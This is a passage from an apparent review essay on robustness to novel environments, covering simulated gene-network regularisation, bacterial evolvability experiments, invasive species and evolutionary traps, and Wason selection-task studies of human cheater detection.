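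Overfitting was hard to avoid with so few targets. If the two forms of each part are labelled A and B, any two parts must have the same label in at least two of the three targets or different labels in at least two, so every pair looks associated. Over the full set of eight targets, these associations cancel out. Nothing in the three targets distinguished accidental associations from lasting ones, and connections that reproduced the accidental ones improved the network's fitness in the meantime.

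Kouvaris and colleagues tried three remedies that machine-learning engineers already used. The first added a little random noise to the target in each generation, which made its exact details harder to match. (Dropout, which disables random parts of a neural network during training, is a related method.) Noise slowed the overfitting but did not stop it. The second was a penalty based on the square of each connection's strength, which favours weak connections. It kept the generalisation error near the lowest level the basic runs had reached before overfitting. With either remedy, the network produced unfamiliar targets more readily than before, but there was one target it still could not produce.

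The third remedy was a cost based on the strength of the connections, regardless of sign. It brought the generalisation error to zero, and the network produced all eight bodies. Engineers call this kind of penalty regularisation. The researchers describe this one as favouring fewer connections, although the formula adds up their strengths rather than counting them.

The two costs differ in how they treat weak connections. Suppose one connection has a strength of 1 and another has a strength of 0.1. If the cost is the square of the strength, weakening the strong connection to 0.9 reduces the cost by 0.19, while removing the weak one reduces it by only 0.01. There is then little selection pressure to remove connections that are already weak. If the cost is the strength itself, each change reduces it by 0.1, so weak connections tend to disappear unless their benefit outweighs their cost. In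 this simulation, the links between different body parts were weak because they reflected associations that held in some targets but not in others. The links within each part were useful in every environment and survived.

In a further test, Kouvaris and colleagues held the connections fixed, let only the starting gene activities evolve, and counted how many generations the network took to reach each of the eight targets, averaged over 1,000 runs per target. Networks that had evolved with noise or with a cost on connections reached the targets faster than those from the basic runs, and those evolved under the third remedy improved most clearly.

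This is strong evidence that selection for present success can prepare a simulated lineage for new targets. But all the new targets were new combinations of parts from earlier targets. The successful penalty also suited this problem because the parts were independent, so removing the links between them did no harm. If long legs had been useful only in combination with long wings, removing that link would have been a mistake, and three examples are not enough for a network to distinguish the two cases.

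Generalisation also depended on the penalty's weight, *λ*. It was perfect when *λ* was between about 0.15 and 0.35, but at 0.4 the cost dominated and the network learned nothing about its environment. For noise and the squared cost, Kouvaris and colleagues reported the best settings they found, judged by performance on all eight targets. Natural selection cannot choose settings this way, because future environments do not affect present fitness. Real connections between genes do have costs, such as the energy a cell uses to make regulatory proteins, but these costs are not necessarily the right size for generalisation.

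Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, found that selection can limit complexity even without such a penalty. They started from a mathematical identity between selection and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs from evidence. Selection changes a type's share of the population according to its fitness, just as Bayes' rule changes a hypothesis's probability according to the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis. If two types start with equal shares and have fitnesses of 0.9 and 0.3, their new shares are 75 and 25 per cent. Two equally probable hypotheses would also end up at 75 and 25 per cent if the likelihoods of the evidence under them were 0.9 and 0.3.

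Bayesian learning tends to favour hypotheses that are no more complex than the evidence warrants. To see whether selection does the same, Rappeport and Nitzan simulated organisms as mathematical functions that turned an environmental cue, such as temperature, into a phenotype. An organism's complexity was the number of adjustable parameters in its function, and the environment's complexity was the number of parameters in the function that gave the ideal response. They had 2,000 organisms of each level of complexity compete, and added noise that no cue could predict.

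In any one generation, the fittest organism usually belonged to the most complex group. But it was a different organism each time, because its success depended on that generation's cue and noise. Over the long run, the winners usually had the same complexity as the environment. As with bet-hedging, the type with the highest geometric mean of fitness eventually wins, which favours steady performance over brief success. The match in complexity was close for simple linear functions, but only a general tendency for small neural networks.

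When Rappeport and Nitzan replaced the environment's rule with a new one every so often, simpler organisms did better, and their advantage increased with the rate of change. Complex groups contained individuals that suited each new rule, but these were rare at first and did not have time to spread before the rule changed again. Each new rule was unrelated to the last, so every group had to start its search again, and the model had no mutation to supply new types. Simple groups did better because they lost less while searching, so the result is not evidence that they had learned to handle novelty.

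Kouvaris and colleagues took noise and penalties from machine learning and showed that they also work in simulated evolution. If natural selection can generalise because of noise and penalties like these, engineers already have part of what makes evolved organisms robust. They also have the problem of choosing a penalty that suits conditions nobody has seen.

### Selection among lineages

Evolvability arose in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation without any competition between lineages. A single genotype represented the whole population, and a mutation survived only if it raised fitness immediately. Many biologists have doubted that selection between lineages could do much to improve evolvability, because selection on individuals is usually stronger and faster. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) tested whether selection between lineages could improve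 evolvability if lineages had to evolve repeatedly to survive.

The researchers used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which can grow in still liquid in two forms. One form makes cellulose and builds a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. The other makes no cellulose and can live within a mat that other cells have built. Each form creates conditions that favour mutants of the other form. The researchers started a tube with mat-builders, waited six days, and looked for mutants that made no cellulose. They used a single colony of these to start a new tube, waited three days, and looked for new mat-builders. Starting from one colony meant the next change of form always required a new mutation.

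The researchers used four populations of eight lineages each. If a lineage failed to produce the required form in time, they replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Lineages that were better at producing the right mutants therefore spread. Without these replacements, all four populations would have died out early.

One population, labelled B, went through 80 changes of form. At first, mutations in many different genes caused the changes, and some of these mutations led to dead ends because later ones could not easily reverse them. Over time, more and more of the changes involved a single gene. Its protein breaks down a molecule that stimulates cellulose production, so cells without a working copy of the gene build mats. Bacteria began to gain and lose copies of a seven-letter DNA sequence within this gene.

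Gaining or losing copies of this sequence works as a reversible switch because cells read genes three letters at a time. An extra copy adds seven letters, which shifts the reading of everything after it and disables the protein. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene. So does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. With more copies, the DNA strands slip out of line more easily during replication, so the number of copies changes more often.

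This site evolved in stages. Earlier mutations, each favoured at the time because it restored the form without cellulose, had made the cell read the gene about 30 times as actively. As a side effect, the more active gene mutated in this way about three times as often. One extra copy of the sequence increased the rate a further 150-fold, and with five extra copies it was more than 10,000 times the original rate. The mutation rate in the rest of the genome did not change. As switching at this site became common, the share of lineages that died out at each change of form fell from 26 to 10 per cent.

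In two of the other three populations, A and C, lineages that had lost the use of a DNA repair gene took over. Their mutation rates rose across the whole genome, about 300-fold in A and 350-fold in C. This made them better at producing the required form but exposed all their other genes to damage. Population D evolved no lasting solution. All its lineages failed at the 48th change of form, and the researchers ended that part of the experiment.

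Even in population B, lineages that had gained several copies of the sequence at the highly mutable site periodically went back to one, and some continued to die out. Barnett and colleagues suspected that their bacteria had too much time and too many cells to need an extreme mutation rate, so they started 32 new lineages from a bacterium with one extra copy, reduced the population size by a factor of 30, and gave each lineage only 24 hours to change form. Every lineage that made its first change by losing the extra copy died out at the next change. The surviving lineages descended from those that instead gained three copies. After ten changes, the survivors averaged eight extra copies, and some had 16.

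*Adaptation with foresight* (2025), a Max Planck Society press release about the experiment, quotes Rainey as saying that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". His caution is appropriate, because the bacteria were prepared for a recurring condition, as a perennial plant is for winter, and not for a new one. They had switched between the same two forms dozens of times, and the lineages that remained were those whose mutations made the next switch likely. In the 24-hour test, the conditions returned faster than before, but the two forms stayed the same.

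When mat-builders changed form through the seven-letter sequence, 19 of 91 changes came with additional mutations elsewhere, compared with 10 of 167 when they changed through other mutations. Some of these additional mutations were helpful, and in one line of descent two of them together raised the mat-building form's fitness by about 40 per cent. Barnett and colleagues suggest that bacteria that switch early have more time to adapt in other ways before the next change. The extra time to adapt could help in new conditions, but in this experiment the bacteria stayed in the same kind of tube.

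Disease-causing bacteria have many natural sites of this kind, which help them evade immune systems. Barnett and colleagues argue that several sites could prepare bacteria for novel situations, because each site can switch independently. Ten sites with two states each would allow 1,024 combinations, including some that no ancestor had. This recombination resembles that of the goals in Parter and colleagues' simulations, but the experiment did not test the idea.

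*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* treats the experiment as proof that evolvability can itself evolve. One population is enough to show that this is possible, but estimating how common it is would take more than four. Barnett and colleagues call their method "contrived" and say that such strict selection on lineages is probably limited in nature, although bacteria that must survive immune attacks and pass from host to host may experience something similar. The failure rate was also high. Even after the improvement, one lineage in ten died at each change, and a whole population was lost.

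### A preference that became harmful

Adapting to one condition can also leave an organism worse prepared for a choice it already faces. An evolutionary trap is a new condition in which a response that used to help an organism now harms it. If the response is a choice of where to live, biologists call the condition an ecological trap. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) report that one developed during an experiment with two-spotted spider mites, tiny plant-eating pests common in greenhouses.

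The mites came from a laboratory stock that lived on tomato plants. In each of ten generations, the researchers placed 100 females from each population on a strip of film between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf and waited 24 hours. In four populations, only the mites that had moved to tomato could produce the next generation. In four others, only those on cucumber could, and in the last four the rule alternated between the two. The selected mites then bred on tomato, whichever leaf they had chosen.

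The researchers expected preferences to diverge, but mites in all three groups continued to favour cucumber, and selection had no clear effect on this preference. At the start, females produced similar numbers of offspring on both plants. By the end, the mites' ability to live on the plants had shifted, and females did better on tomato, although the plants themselves had not changed. Their unchanged preference therefore led them to the worse plant.

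Adaptation seems to have been only part of the cause of the trap, although the paper's subtitle describes the trap as emerging "from adaptation". Performance on cucumber also fell relative to tomato in the original stock, which the researchers had not selected for any preference. Mortier and Bonte think that the mites probably became worse at living on cucumber through genetic drift (random changes that have large effects in small populations), while continued life on tomato prevented a similar decline there. The first measurements also came from only a few families, so the starting point is uncertain.

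The experiment is better evidence that selection can fail to correct a response. Selection on preference was about as strong as the researchers could make it, since mites that chose wrongly left no offspring. Mortier and Bonte suggest that the population had too little inherited variation in preference for selection to act on. Mites raised on cucumber chose it more often than mites raised on tomato, but this plasticity did not remove the trap. If some of an organism's traits can evolve and others cannot, adaptation in the traits that evolve may make the others harmful.

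### When the past offers less guidance

Two experiments with antibiotics test what happens when bacteria face a danger that their recent history has not prepared them for. In one, described in *Evolutionary innovation using EDGE, a system for localized elevated mutagenesis*, Yi, Kazlauskas and Travisano (2020) engineered bacteria so that a chosen gene mutated much faster than the rest of the genome. The bacteria readily evolved resistance to a novel antibiotic, provided that the fast-mutating gene was relevant to resistance. This suggests that a highly mutable site like the one in population B can help against a new danger, but only if it is in the right place. Yi and colleagues could choose a suitable gene because they knew what the danger would be, whereas past selection puts such sites where they were useful against earlier dangers.

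The other experiment used bacteria from a long-term study in which twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* have evolved separately for decades under the same conditions, without antibiotics. *Historical contingency in the evolution of antibiotic resistance* reports that lineages from this study still differed in how well they could evolve resistance. In this case, their past evolution had constrained further adaptation. Earlier research on the same twelve populations found the opposite effect. One population had accumulated mutations that later enabled it to evolve a new metabolic ability, which the other eleven did not evolve. In both cases, the mutations had built up for reasons unrelated to the new task, and whether they helped was a matter of luck.

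In these experiments, populations that evolved under varied conditions have the clearest advantage when old conditions return, and they often keep it when familiar conditions are combined in new ways. When one component was unfamiliar, Parter and colleagues' circuits kept the advantage but their RNA did not. When the new goals were unrelated to earlier ones, the advantage disappeared. None of the experiments shows selection producing a general ability to cope with new conditions. They also mostly measure how quickly a lineage recovers over generations, after many of its members have failed, rather than how well an individual copes when conditions first change.

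## Field records of species in unfamiliar environments

People have carried thousands of species to places where their ancestors never lived. Each introduction is a rough test of how a species copes with new conditions, and together they cover far more species than any laboratory could. But nobody controlled which species travelled, how many individuals arrived or how unfamiliar the destination was.

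### The zebra mussel

The zebra mussel, a small freshwater shellfish, is native to a limited area of southern Russia and Ukraine. It spread through Europe after people built canals. Griffiths, Schloesser and colleagues (1991), in *Distribution and dispersal of the zebra mussel (Dreissena polymorpha)*, estimated that it reached Lake St. Clair, between Lake Huron and Lake Erie, in late 1986, probably in ballast water from an ocean-going ship. Biologists discovered it there in June 1988. By the end of 1990 it had reached all five Great Lakes, and by 2010 it lived in 729 inland lakes, reservoirs and quarries in the United States and Canada, according to *Will the Displacement of Zebra Mussels by Quagga Mussels Increase Water Clarity in Shallow Lakes during Summer?* The mussels also clog water pipes. McCartney, Auch and colleagues (2021) report in *The genome of the zebra mussel, Dreissena polymorpha*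 that this cost power companies more than $3 billion between 1993 and 1999 in the Great Lakes region alone.

Griffiths and colleagues attributed the zebra mussel's rapid spread to its many offspring, its free-floating larvae, the ability of its young to drift, and boat traffic. Adults attach to rocks and other hard surfaces with strong fibres called byssal threads. These threads also grip boat hulls and water pipes, which are new in the mussel's history. The threads also helped the mussel against North America's native freshwater molluscs, which have none. Zebra mussels attach to these molluscs and smother them, so the native animals faced a more unfamiliar condition than the mussels did.

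Heat is a better test of the zebra mussel's own robustness. In the lower Mississippi, the water stays close to the mussel's lethal limit of 29–30 °C for three months each summer. Mussels there grow in early spring and stop in summer, when more northerly populations are growing and spawning. North American zebra mussels also survive higher temperatures than European ones. McCartney and colleagues leave open how much of this is evolutionary adaptation and how much is individual adjustment, even though the mussel's success has been well studied.

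The zebra mussel's success has not lasted everywhere. The quagga mussel, a close relative that arrived slightly later, has since replaced it in much of the Great Lakes.

### How often introductions succeed

The zebra mussel is famous because it succeeded, so it should be compared with introduced species that failed. According to the "tens rule", a rule of thumb from 1996, about 10 per cent of introduced species form self-sustaining populations, and about 10 per cent of those become invasive. The Northeast Climate Adaptation Science Center notes in *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024) that the rule came from small samples of species in a few parts of Great Britain and Australia.

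Later counts mostly found higher rates. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke, 2008) extended the count of mammals and birds to the whole world, and *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) examined amphibians and reptiles worldwide.

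| Group | Share of introduced species that establish | Share of established species that become invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Tens rule | 10% | 10% |
| Vertebrates moved between Europe and North America (Jeschke and Strayer) | about 50% | about 50% |
| Mammals worldwide (Jeschke) | 79% | 63% |
| Birds worldwide (Jeschke) | 50% | 34% |
| Amphibians worldwide (Ferreira and colleagues) | 67% | not counted |
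| Reptiles worldwide (Ferreira and colleagues) | 62% | not counted |
| Plants worldwide (NE CASC) | not counted | 17–25% |

The last column combines two definitions, since the vertebrate studies count species that spread and the plant study counts species that do harm. Even so, Jeschke and Strayer's figures imply that about one introduced species in four becomes invasive, compared with one in a hundred under the tens rule.

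These percentages are less exact than they look. Ferreira and colleagues had records of 206 successful amphibian introductions and 165 failures, a success rate of 56 per cent rather than 67. They had 560 successes and 641 failures for reptiles, or 47 per cent. The higher figures are means, and they probably differ because averaging over species or places gives less weight to those with many records.

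Some failures also go unrecorded. For example, biologists may never learn of a few escaped lizards that die within a month. Ferreira and colleagues found lower success rates in Europe and North America, where they presumed the data were better. One would expect this pattern if people elsewhere had missed more failures.

### Which species travel, and in what numbers

The success rate of one-half comes only from species that people have moved, so it does not show that a typical species has an even chance in a new place. Jeschke and Strayer found that only about 5 per cent of the native vertebrates of Europe and North America had ever been introduced to the other continent. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* used worldwide data on 232 mammal species that had been introduced somewhere and 3,458 that had not. People tend to move animals that they farm, hunt or keep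 as pets, and they accidentally carry animals that live near them. These animals may well be hardier than average, or better suited to the farms and towns where they arrive.

*Contrasting determinants for the introduction and establishment success of exotic birds in Taiwan* reports that, among bird species introduced to Taiwan, those that had already invaded at least two other countries had a 59 per cent chance of establishing there, compared with 23 per cent for the rest. Repeat invaders may be good at coping with new places, but they may also be popular cage birds that escape in large numbers wherever people sell them.

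Species are more likely to establish themselves in a new environment when more individuals are released. Ecologists call the number released, whether at once or over several attempts, propagule pressure. Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, combined 56 studies of its effect on establishment. The average correlation was about 0.44, and it was positive in every subset of the data. Some of this correlation may reflect other factors, such as how fast a species breeds, because analyses that also included other factors found a weaker effect.

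The most direct evidence comes from 11 experiments that released groups of different sizes and recorded which ones survived. Releasing ten times as many animals multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. For example, if a group of ten has a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4), a group of a hundred has a chance of about 73 per cent (odds of 11 to 4). Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 individuals.

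A large group of released animals is more robust than a small one because it has more protection against bad luck, not because its individual members cope better with the new place. A low or high success rate in the field records might therefore reflect only how few or how many animals people released at a time. Jeschke had no worldwide data on numbers released and left the causes of his success rates to later research.

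The records also contain exceptions. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* reports that five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 founded a population that spread across Europe in less than three decades. A single failed release can also make a successful coloniser look like a poor one. European starlings now live throughout the United States, but a release of 35 pairs around Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892 evidently failed, according to *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds in New Zealand, Australia and the United States*. Oregon's first accepted record of the species dates from 1943.

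### Whether the new place is new

A species needs little robustness to survive in a distant country if the climate there is the same as at home. A species' climatic niche is the set of climates in which it lives. To see whether a species has kept its niche in a new region, ecologists record the temperature, rainfall and similar conditions at each place where it lives, then compare the conditions in its native range with those in its new one.

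*Climatic niche shifts are rare among terrestrial plant invaders* (Petitpierre, Kueffer and colleagues, 2012) examined 50 land plants that had moved between Eurasia, North America and Australia, and found an appreciable shift in fewer than 15 per cent of them. But *Climatic niche shifts are common in introduced plants* (2017) found shifts in 65 to 100 per cent of 815 species on five continents, depending on the measure used. A later synthesis that included animals, *Most invasive species largely conserve their climatic niche* (Liu, Wolter and colleagues, 2020), supported the 2012 finding overall, although aquatic species had kept less of their original niche.

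Part of the disagreement comes from which climates researchers choose to count. Suppose a plant's native region has average winter temperatures between 0 and 10 °C. People take it to a region where they range from −10 to 10 °C, and it spreads to places at −4 °C. Petitpierre and colleagues compared only climates found in both regions, so they would have left those places out. This is sensible if the question is whether the plant's requirements have changed, because it never had the chance to grow at −4 °C in its native region. But a study of robustness to novelty needs the cases this method leaves out.

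Whether a study includes all climates or only those shared by the native and introduced ranges does not fully explain how often it finds niche shifts. *Niche dynamics of alien species do not differ among sexual and apomictic flowering plants* found frequent shifts when it included all climates, and much the same result when it included only shared ones.

How much a species' niche appears to shift also depends on how similarity is measured. *Niche Conservatism Shapes Invasion Patterns of Opuntia Species*, a study of prickly pears, reports that more than 89 per cent of the conditions in the invaded range fell within the native niche, and only 2 to 10 per cent were new. But the overlap between the native and invaded niches was only 0.28 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical. The plants lived in mostly familiar climates but were common in different parts of them.

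In *Invasion ratcheting in the zebra mussel (Dreissena polymorpha)* (2013), Gallardo, zu Ermgassen and Aldridge used only the zebra mussel's native range to build a statistical model of where it could live. The model correctly predicted the regions of Europe and North America that the mussel colonised first, but not those it reached later. A model based on its European range failed in North America, and one based on its North American range failed in Europe. Gallardo and colleagues think that the mussel expanded its niche several times and that each expansion helped it spread further. In *Species distribution models have limited spatial transferability for invasive species* (2020), Liu and colleagues tested models for 235 invasive species and found that they generally transferred poorly from one range to another.

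A familiar climate seems to help many species get established, and a substantial minority, perhaps a majority, then move into somewhat different ones. But a species that lives in a new climate may have been able to tolerate it all along, and competitors, diseases or a stretch of sea may have kept it out of similar places at home. The prickly pear study favours this explanation for most of the expansion it found. Riera (2025), in *Which non-native plants tend to occupy similar climates at home and far away from home?*, reports that whether a plant keeps its climatic niche depends largely on how broad that niche was in its native range.

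Climate is only one part of an environment. A plant in a familiar climate may still be exposed to insects that are new to its species, or be free of the insects that ate its ancestors.

### Brain size and flexible behaviour

Some researchers have looked for traits that help animals in many kinds of new environment, and brain size is an obvious candidate. Brains take a lot of energy to grow and run, but according to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, selection favours large ones in variable and unpredictable environments because they let animals change their behaviour quickly. The same ability might help a species in places where it has never lived. This would matter more for AGI than the mussel's threads do, because machines can also learn.

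*Smart Moves* examined amphibians and reptiles that people had moved to new places. Species with larger brains for their body size established themselves more often. The pattern held across families and within six of the seven world regions in the study. In Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. The researchers suggest that food is scarcer there, so the food a large brain requires outweighs its benefits. They also cite earlier work that found the same association in birds and mammals.

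Agreement across four classes of animal is fairly good evidence that brain size is associated with invasion success, but not that the effect is large. In 2006, Jeschke and Strayer wrote in *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* that they knew of no generally strong predictor of invasion success other than propagule pressure (how many animals are released, and how often). The association with brain size could also arise because people prefer to keep clever animals and so release more of them.

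Other studies complicate the picture:

- *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* found no evidence that larger-brained parrots were more likely to breed in the wild in the United States (*p* = 0.341, meaning that chance alone would often produce a difference as big as the one observed). Only the time since a species first appeared made a significant difference. The researchers call their model cursory, and it did not include the number of birds released. Parrots are also large-brained as a group, so a comparison among them could easily miss an effect that separates parrots from pigeons.
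- Birds on oceanic islands tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives, which might suggest that large-brained birds are better colonists. But *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* reconstructed the brain sizes of their ancestors and found no significant difference between lineages that went on to colonise islands and those that did not. The brains apparently grew after the birds arrived. This is a less likely explanation for species that people have introduced, because most of those arrived too recently for much evolution.
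- Grouse live all year in highly seasonal places without having large brains. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* uses them as an example of a group that copes with variable conditions in some other way.

Many birds have moved into cities, a new environment for them, without being carried there by people. *Inter-Individual Variability in Fear of Humans and Relative Brain Size of the Species Are Related to Contemporary Urban Invasion in Birds* found that a species' success in cities was linked to its relative brain size and to how much its individuals varied in how close they let people come before flying off. This variation resembles bet-hedging, since no single bird has to be flexible. Flexible behaviour probably helps animals establish themselves in new places, but it is one of several ways to do so and does not work everywhere.

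### Evolutionary traps

The same flexibility depends on cues, which can become misleading. Animals rarely perceive directly what is good for them, so they respond to a sight, smell or sound that used to accompany it. *Rapid environmental change in games* (Trimmer, Barrett and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual explanation of evolutionary traps, which is that the result of a sudden change depends on how well the old cue matches the new situation.

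Mayflies lay their eggs in water. They find it partly by polarised light, in which the waves vibrate mostly in one plane, because a flat water surface reflects light of this kind. Before people built roads, few other large surfaces did. Smooth, dark asphalt also reflects polarised light, and mayflies sometimes lay their eggs on it, where the eggs dry out. The insects still detect polarised light correctly, but it is no longer a reliable sign of water.

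Some seabirds cannot distinguish floating plastic from plankton (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2024, *Evolution of the polycrisis*), so the cues they use to find food no longer reliably indicate it. Before plastic existed, a bird that ate whatever resembled plankton would seldom have gone wrong, and a more selective bird would probably have missed food. Selection therefore did little to favour finer discrimination. A bird may now go on eating plastic because, by the cues it relies on, it is finding plenty of food.

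A third trap shows what can happen to whole populations. When cane toads spread through Australia, native snakes and lizards treated them as prey, although the toads are highly toxic. The numbers of these predators fell sharply, as Pelletier and Coltman (2018) describe in *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?*

Selection can get a lineage out of such a trap. Native Australian animals have since changed in behaviour and body form in response to the toads. But this takes time that a declining population may not have. In laboratory experiments with large populations of yeast, adaptation took about 25 generations to save a population from extinction, which would be a century for an animal with a generation time of four years. Pelletier and Coltman also describe populations of the Glanville fritillary butterfly in a landscape that people had broken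 into small patches. Selection favoured butterflies that were good at colonising new patches, but the populations still died out.

Many species avoid new conditions instead of coping with them. Pelletier and Coltman cite an analysis of more than 1,700 species whose ranges had moved towards the poles by an average of 6.1 kilometres per decade, which let them stay in roughly the climate they were used to. Moving works less well when a species faces several threats. Of the vertebrate populations in the Living Planet database, which tracks wild populations around the world, 32 per cent faced at least two major threats at once, such as hunting and habitat loss.

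Well-known traps, like well-known invaders, are a selective sample. Biologists write about mayflies on roads because the mistake is so striking, and nobody has counted all the new conditions in which old responses kept working. The cases show that robust, well-adapted animals can fail badly after certain small changes in their environment, but we can't use them to estimate a failure rate to compare with the success rates of introduced species.

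### From records to causes

Trimmer and colleagues show why, even in a very simple model, an animal's long success in its old environment may not predict how it will do in a new one. In the hawk-dove game, two animals meet over a resource worth *V*. A hawk takes it from a dove, and two doves get half each on average. Two hawks fight and the loser suffers harm of size *C*, so each can expect (*V* − *C*)/2. The two strategies do equally well when the share of hawks is *V*/*C*, which is one-half if *V* = 1 and *C* = 2.

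Three mechanisms can produce this share. Half the animals may be born hawks and half doves, every animal may choose at random in each encounter, or every animal may judge the value of the resource and play hawk with probability *V*/*C*. The table gives the average payoff per encounter before and just after a sudden change in *V*, calculated from their formulas.

| Mechanism | Before (*V* = 1) | Resource loses value (*V* = 0.5) | Resource gains value (*V* = 1.5) |
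|---|---|---|---|
| Born hawks and born doves | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random choice | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Adjustment to *V* | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Before the change, all three populations fight equally often and do equally well. When the resource loses value, the flexible animals fight less and do better than the inflexible ones. When it gains value, the flexible animals fight so much more that they do worse, even though each is doing the best it can given what the others do. A biologist who knew only how often the animals fought before the change could not have predicted either result.

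Field records have the same limitation. They are good evidence that some species cope with places their ancestors never lived in, and they give a rough idea of how often species moved by people do so. But researchers usually have to intervene to find the cause, as in the experiments that released groups of different sizes. Such work on evolutionary change is still scarce. Pelletier and Coltman cite a collection of more than 1,600 records of traits changing over time in wild species, many of them in cities, only 32 per cent of which included any information on whether the change was genetic.

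Biologists could raise young mussels from the lower Mississippi in Louisiana and from a northern lake in the same warm tanks. If the Louisiana mussels survived better, that would suggest an inherited difference, while equal survival would suggest plasticity. Neither result would settle whether selection had favoured a general ability to cope with new conditions, because mussels that can adjust to heat may be able to do so only because their ancestors' rivers had hot summers.

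## Experiments on human reasoning in unfamiliar conditions

People reason usefully about chess, tax law and quantum physics, although natural selection could not have adapted them to any of these subjects. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that selection could not explain this ability. He argued that abstract intelligence was useless to early humans and must therefore be the work of an intelligent designer (Pinker, 2010, *The cognitive niche*).

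There are three main explanations of how people can solve unfamiliar problems without a designer having prepared them. Selection may have given people specialised abilities for particular ancestral problems, which also work on new problems that are similar enough. People may instead have a general capacity to work out what causes what. Or they may rely mostly on culture, which accumulates solutions that nobody could have invented alone. All three may be partly true, but they predict different failures. Specialised abilities should fail on problems unlike ancestral ones, causal reasoning should fail when people have too little knowledge to start from, and people who rely on culture should fail when they lose contact with it.

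### Detecting cheaters

In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that became a standard test of reasoning. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Someone claims that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the claim?

Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule. The A might have an odd number on its back and the 7 might have a vowel, so both need checking. The K cannot break the rule because it has no vowel, and the 4 cannot because the rule allows an even number with any letter. According to *Tversky and Kahneman’s Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students who tried the puzzle solved it, while 46 per cent chose the A and the 4, and 33 per cent chose only the A.

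The puzzle becomes much easier when the cards stand for people and the rule is one they must obey. In *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) describe a version in which a police officer checks four people in a bar. One is drinking beer, one is drinking Coke, one is 24 and one is 16. The rule is that beer drinkers must be over 18. Checking the beer drinker and the 16-year-old is logically the same as turning over the A and the 7, but more than half of people get problems of this kind right.

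People might do well on the bar problem simply because they know about drinking laws. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, therefore used rules that were unfamiliar to the participants. In one story, the men of a tribe want to eat cassava root, an aphrodisiac, but only those with a facial tattoo may eat it. Most people correctly checked the man eating cassava root and the man without a tattoo. Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, put the usual success rate at about 10 per cent for the letter-and-number puzzle and 65 to 80 per cent for problems like the cassava one.

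Cosmides attributed the difference to natural selection. Exchange between unrelated individuals can persist only if they can recognise those who take without giving. Vampire bats, which share blood, seem to recognise a cheat by its full stomach. People make many kinds of deals, so they would need a more abstract ability to notice anyone who takes a benefit without meeting its requirement. *Cognitive Adaptations for Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1992) made this ability part of a broader theory of the mind as a collection of specialised programs.

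A reversed version of the puzzle distinguishes this ability from logical reasoning. Suppose the rule is "If you fill up my car, you may drive it." Logically, the rule is broken if someone fills up the car and doesn't get to drive it, but the cheater is someone who drives it without filling it up. Cosmides found that most people given such problems looked for the cheater, even though that is logically wrong. Their better performance on the ordinary versions therefore did not come from better logical reasoning.

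*A cheater-detection module?* objects that people may be good at reasoning about any rule that says what someone must do, whether or not it involves an exchange. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) replied in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence* with experiments that changed details of the story. If the ability exists to identify people who are likely to cheat again, accidents should not trigger it, even though the person who provided the benefit loses just as much. They report that people looked for violations of an exchange rule only when these were likely to reveal someone who meant to cheat. People did not look for them when the violation was an accident, when it would not benefit the violator, or when the situation made cheating difficult.

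Sperber and Girotto make the more basic objection that people solving the card puzzle may just pick the cards that the story makes seem relevant, without reasoning about the rule at all. In one example, a prince who has abolished unemployment benefits claims that everyone of working age in his country has a job. The obvious counterexample is an unemployed person, and 70 per cent of people chose the right cards, although the story contains no exchange and no cheater. In a control version, the prince claims that everyone over 65 is without a job, and only 25 per cent chose correctly.

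A card-selection experiment used a travel agency's rule that anyone travelling to East Africa must be immunised against cholera. When the rule was in force and participants had to check whether clients had obeyed it, 62 per cent chose the logically correct cards. When the rule was worded identically but the agency had dropped it, and participants had to check whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, 15 per cent did.

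The later experiments by Cosmides and colleagues don't fully answer this objection, because they use the same kind of card problem. A story in which someone breaks a rule by accident may also make the violation seem less relevant. However, Sperber and Girotto's alternative explanation also relies on an evolved ability, one specialised for understanding what speakers mean. The dispute is therefore partly about which specialised ability explains the results.

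Van Lier and colleagues tested whether people detect cheaters automatically. They gave 281 students either a social-exchange problem or an ordinary one. After reading the story, some students had to remember a pattern of four dots while they chose their cards. Remembering the dots lowered scores on the ordinary problem but not on the exchange problem. The difference was statistically significant but small. It also fits Sperber and Girotto's account, since the students could have formed an impression of what was relevant while they read, before they had to remember the dots. An ability can also be automatic without having evolved. Skilled readers recognise words automatically, although writing is only a few thousand years old.

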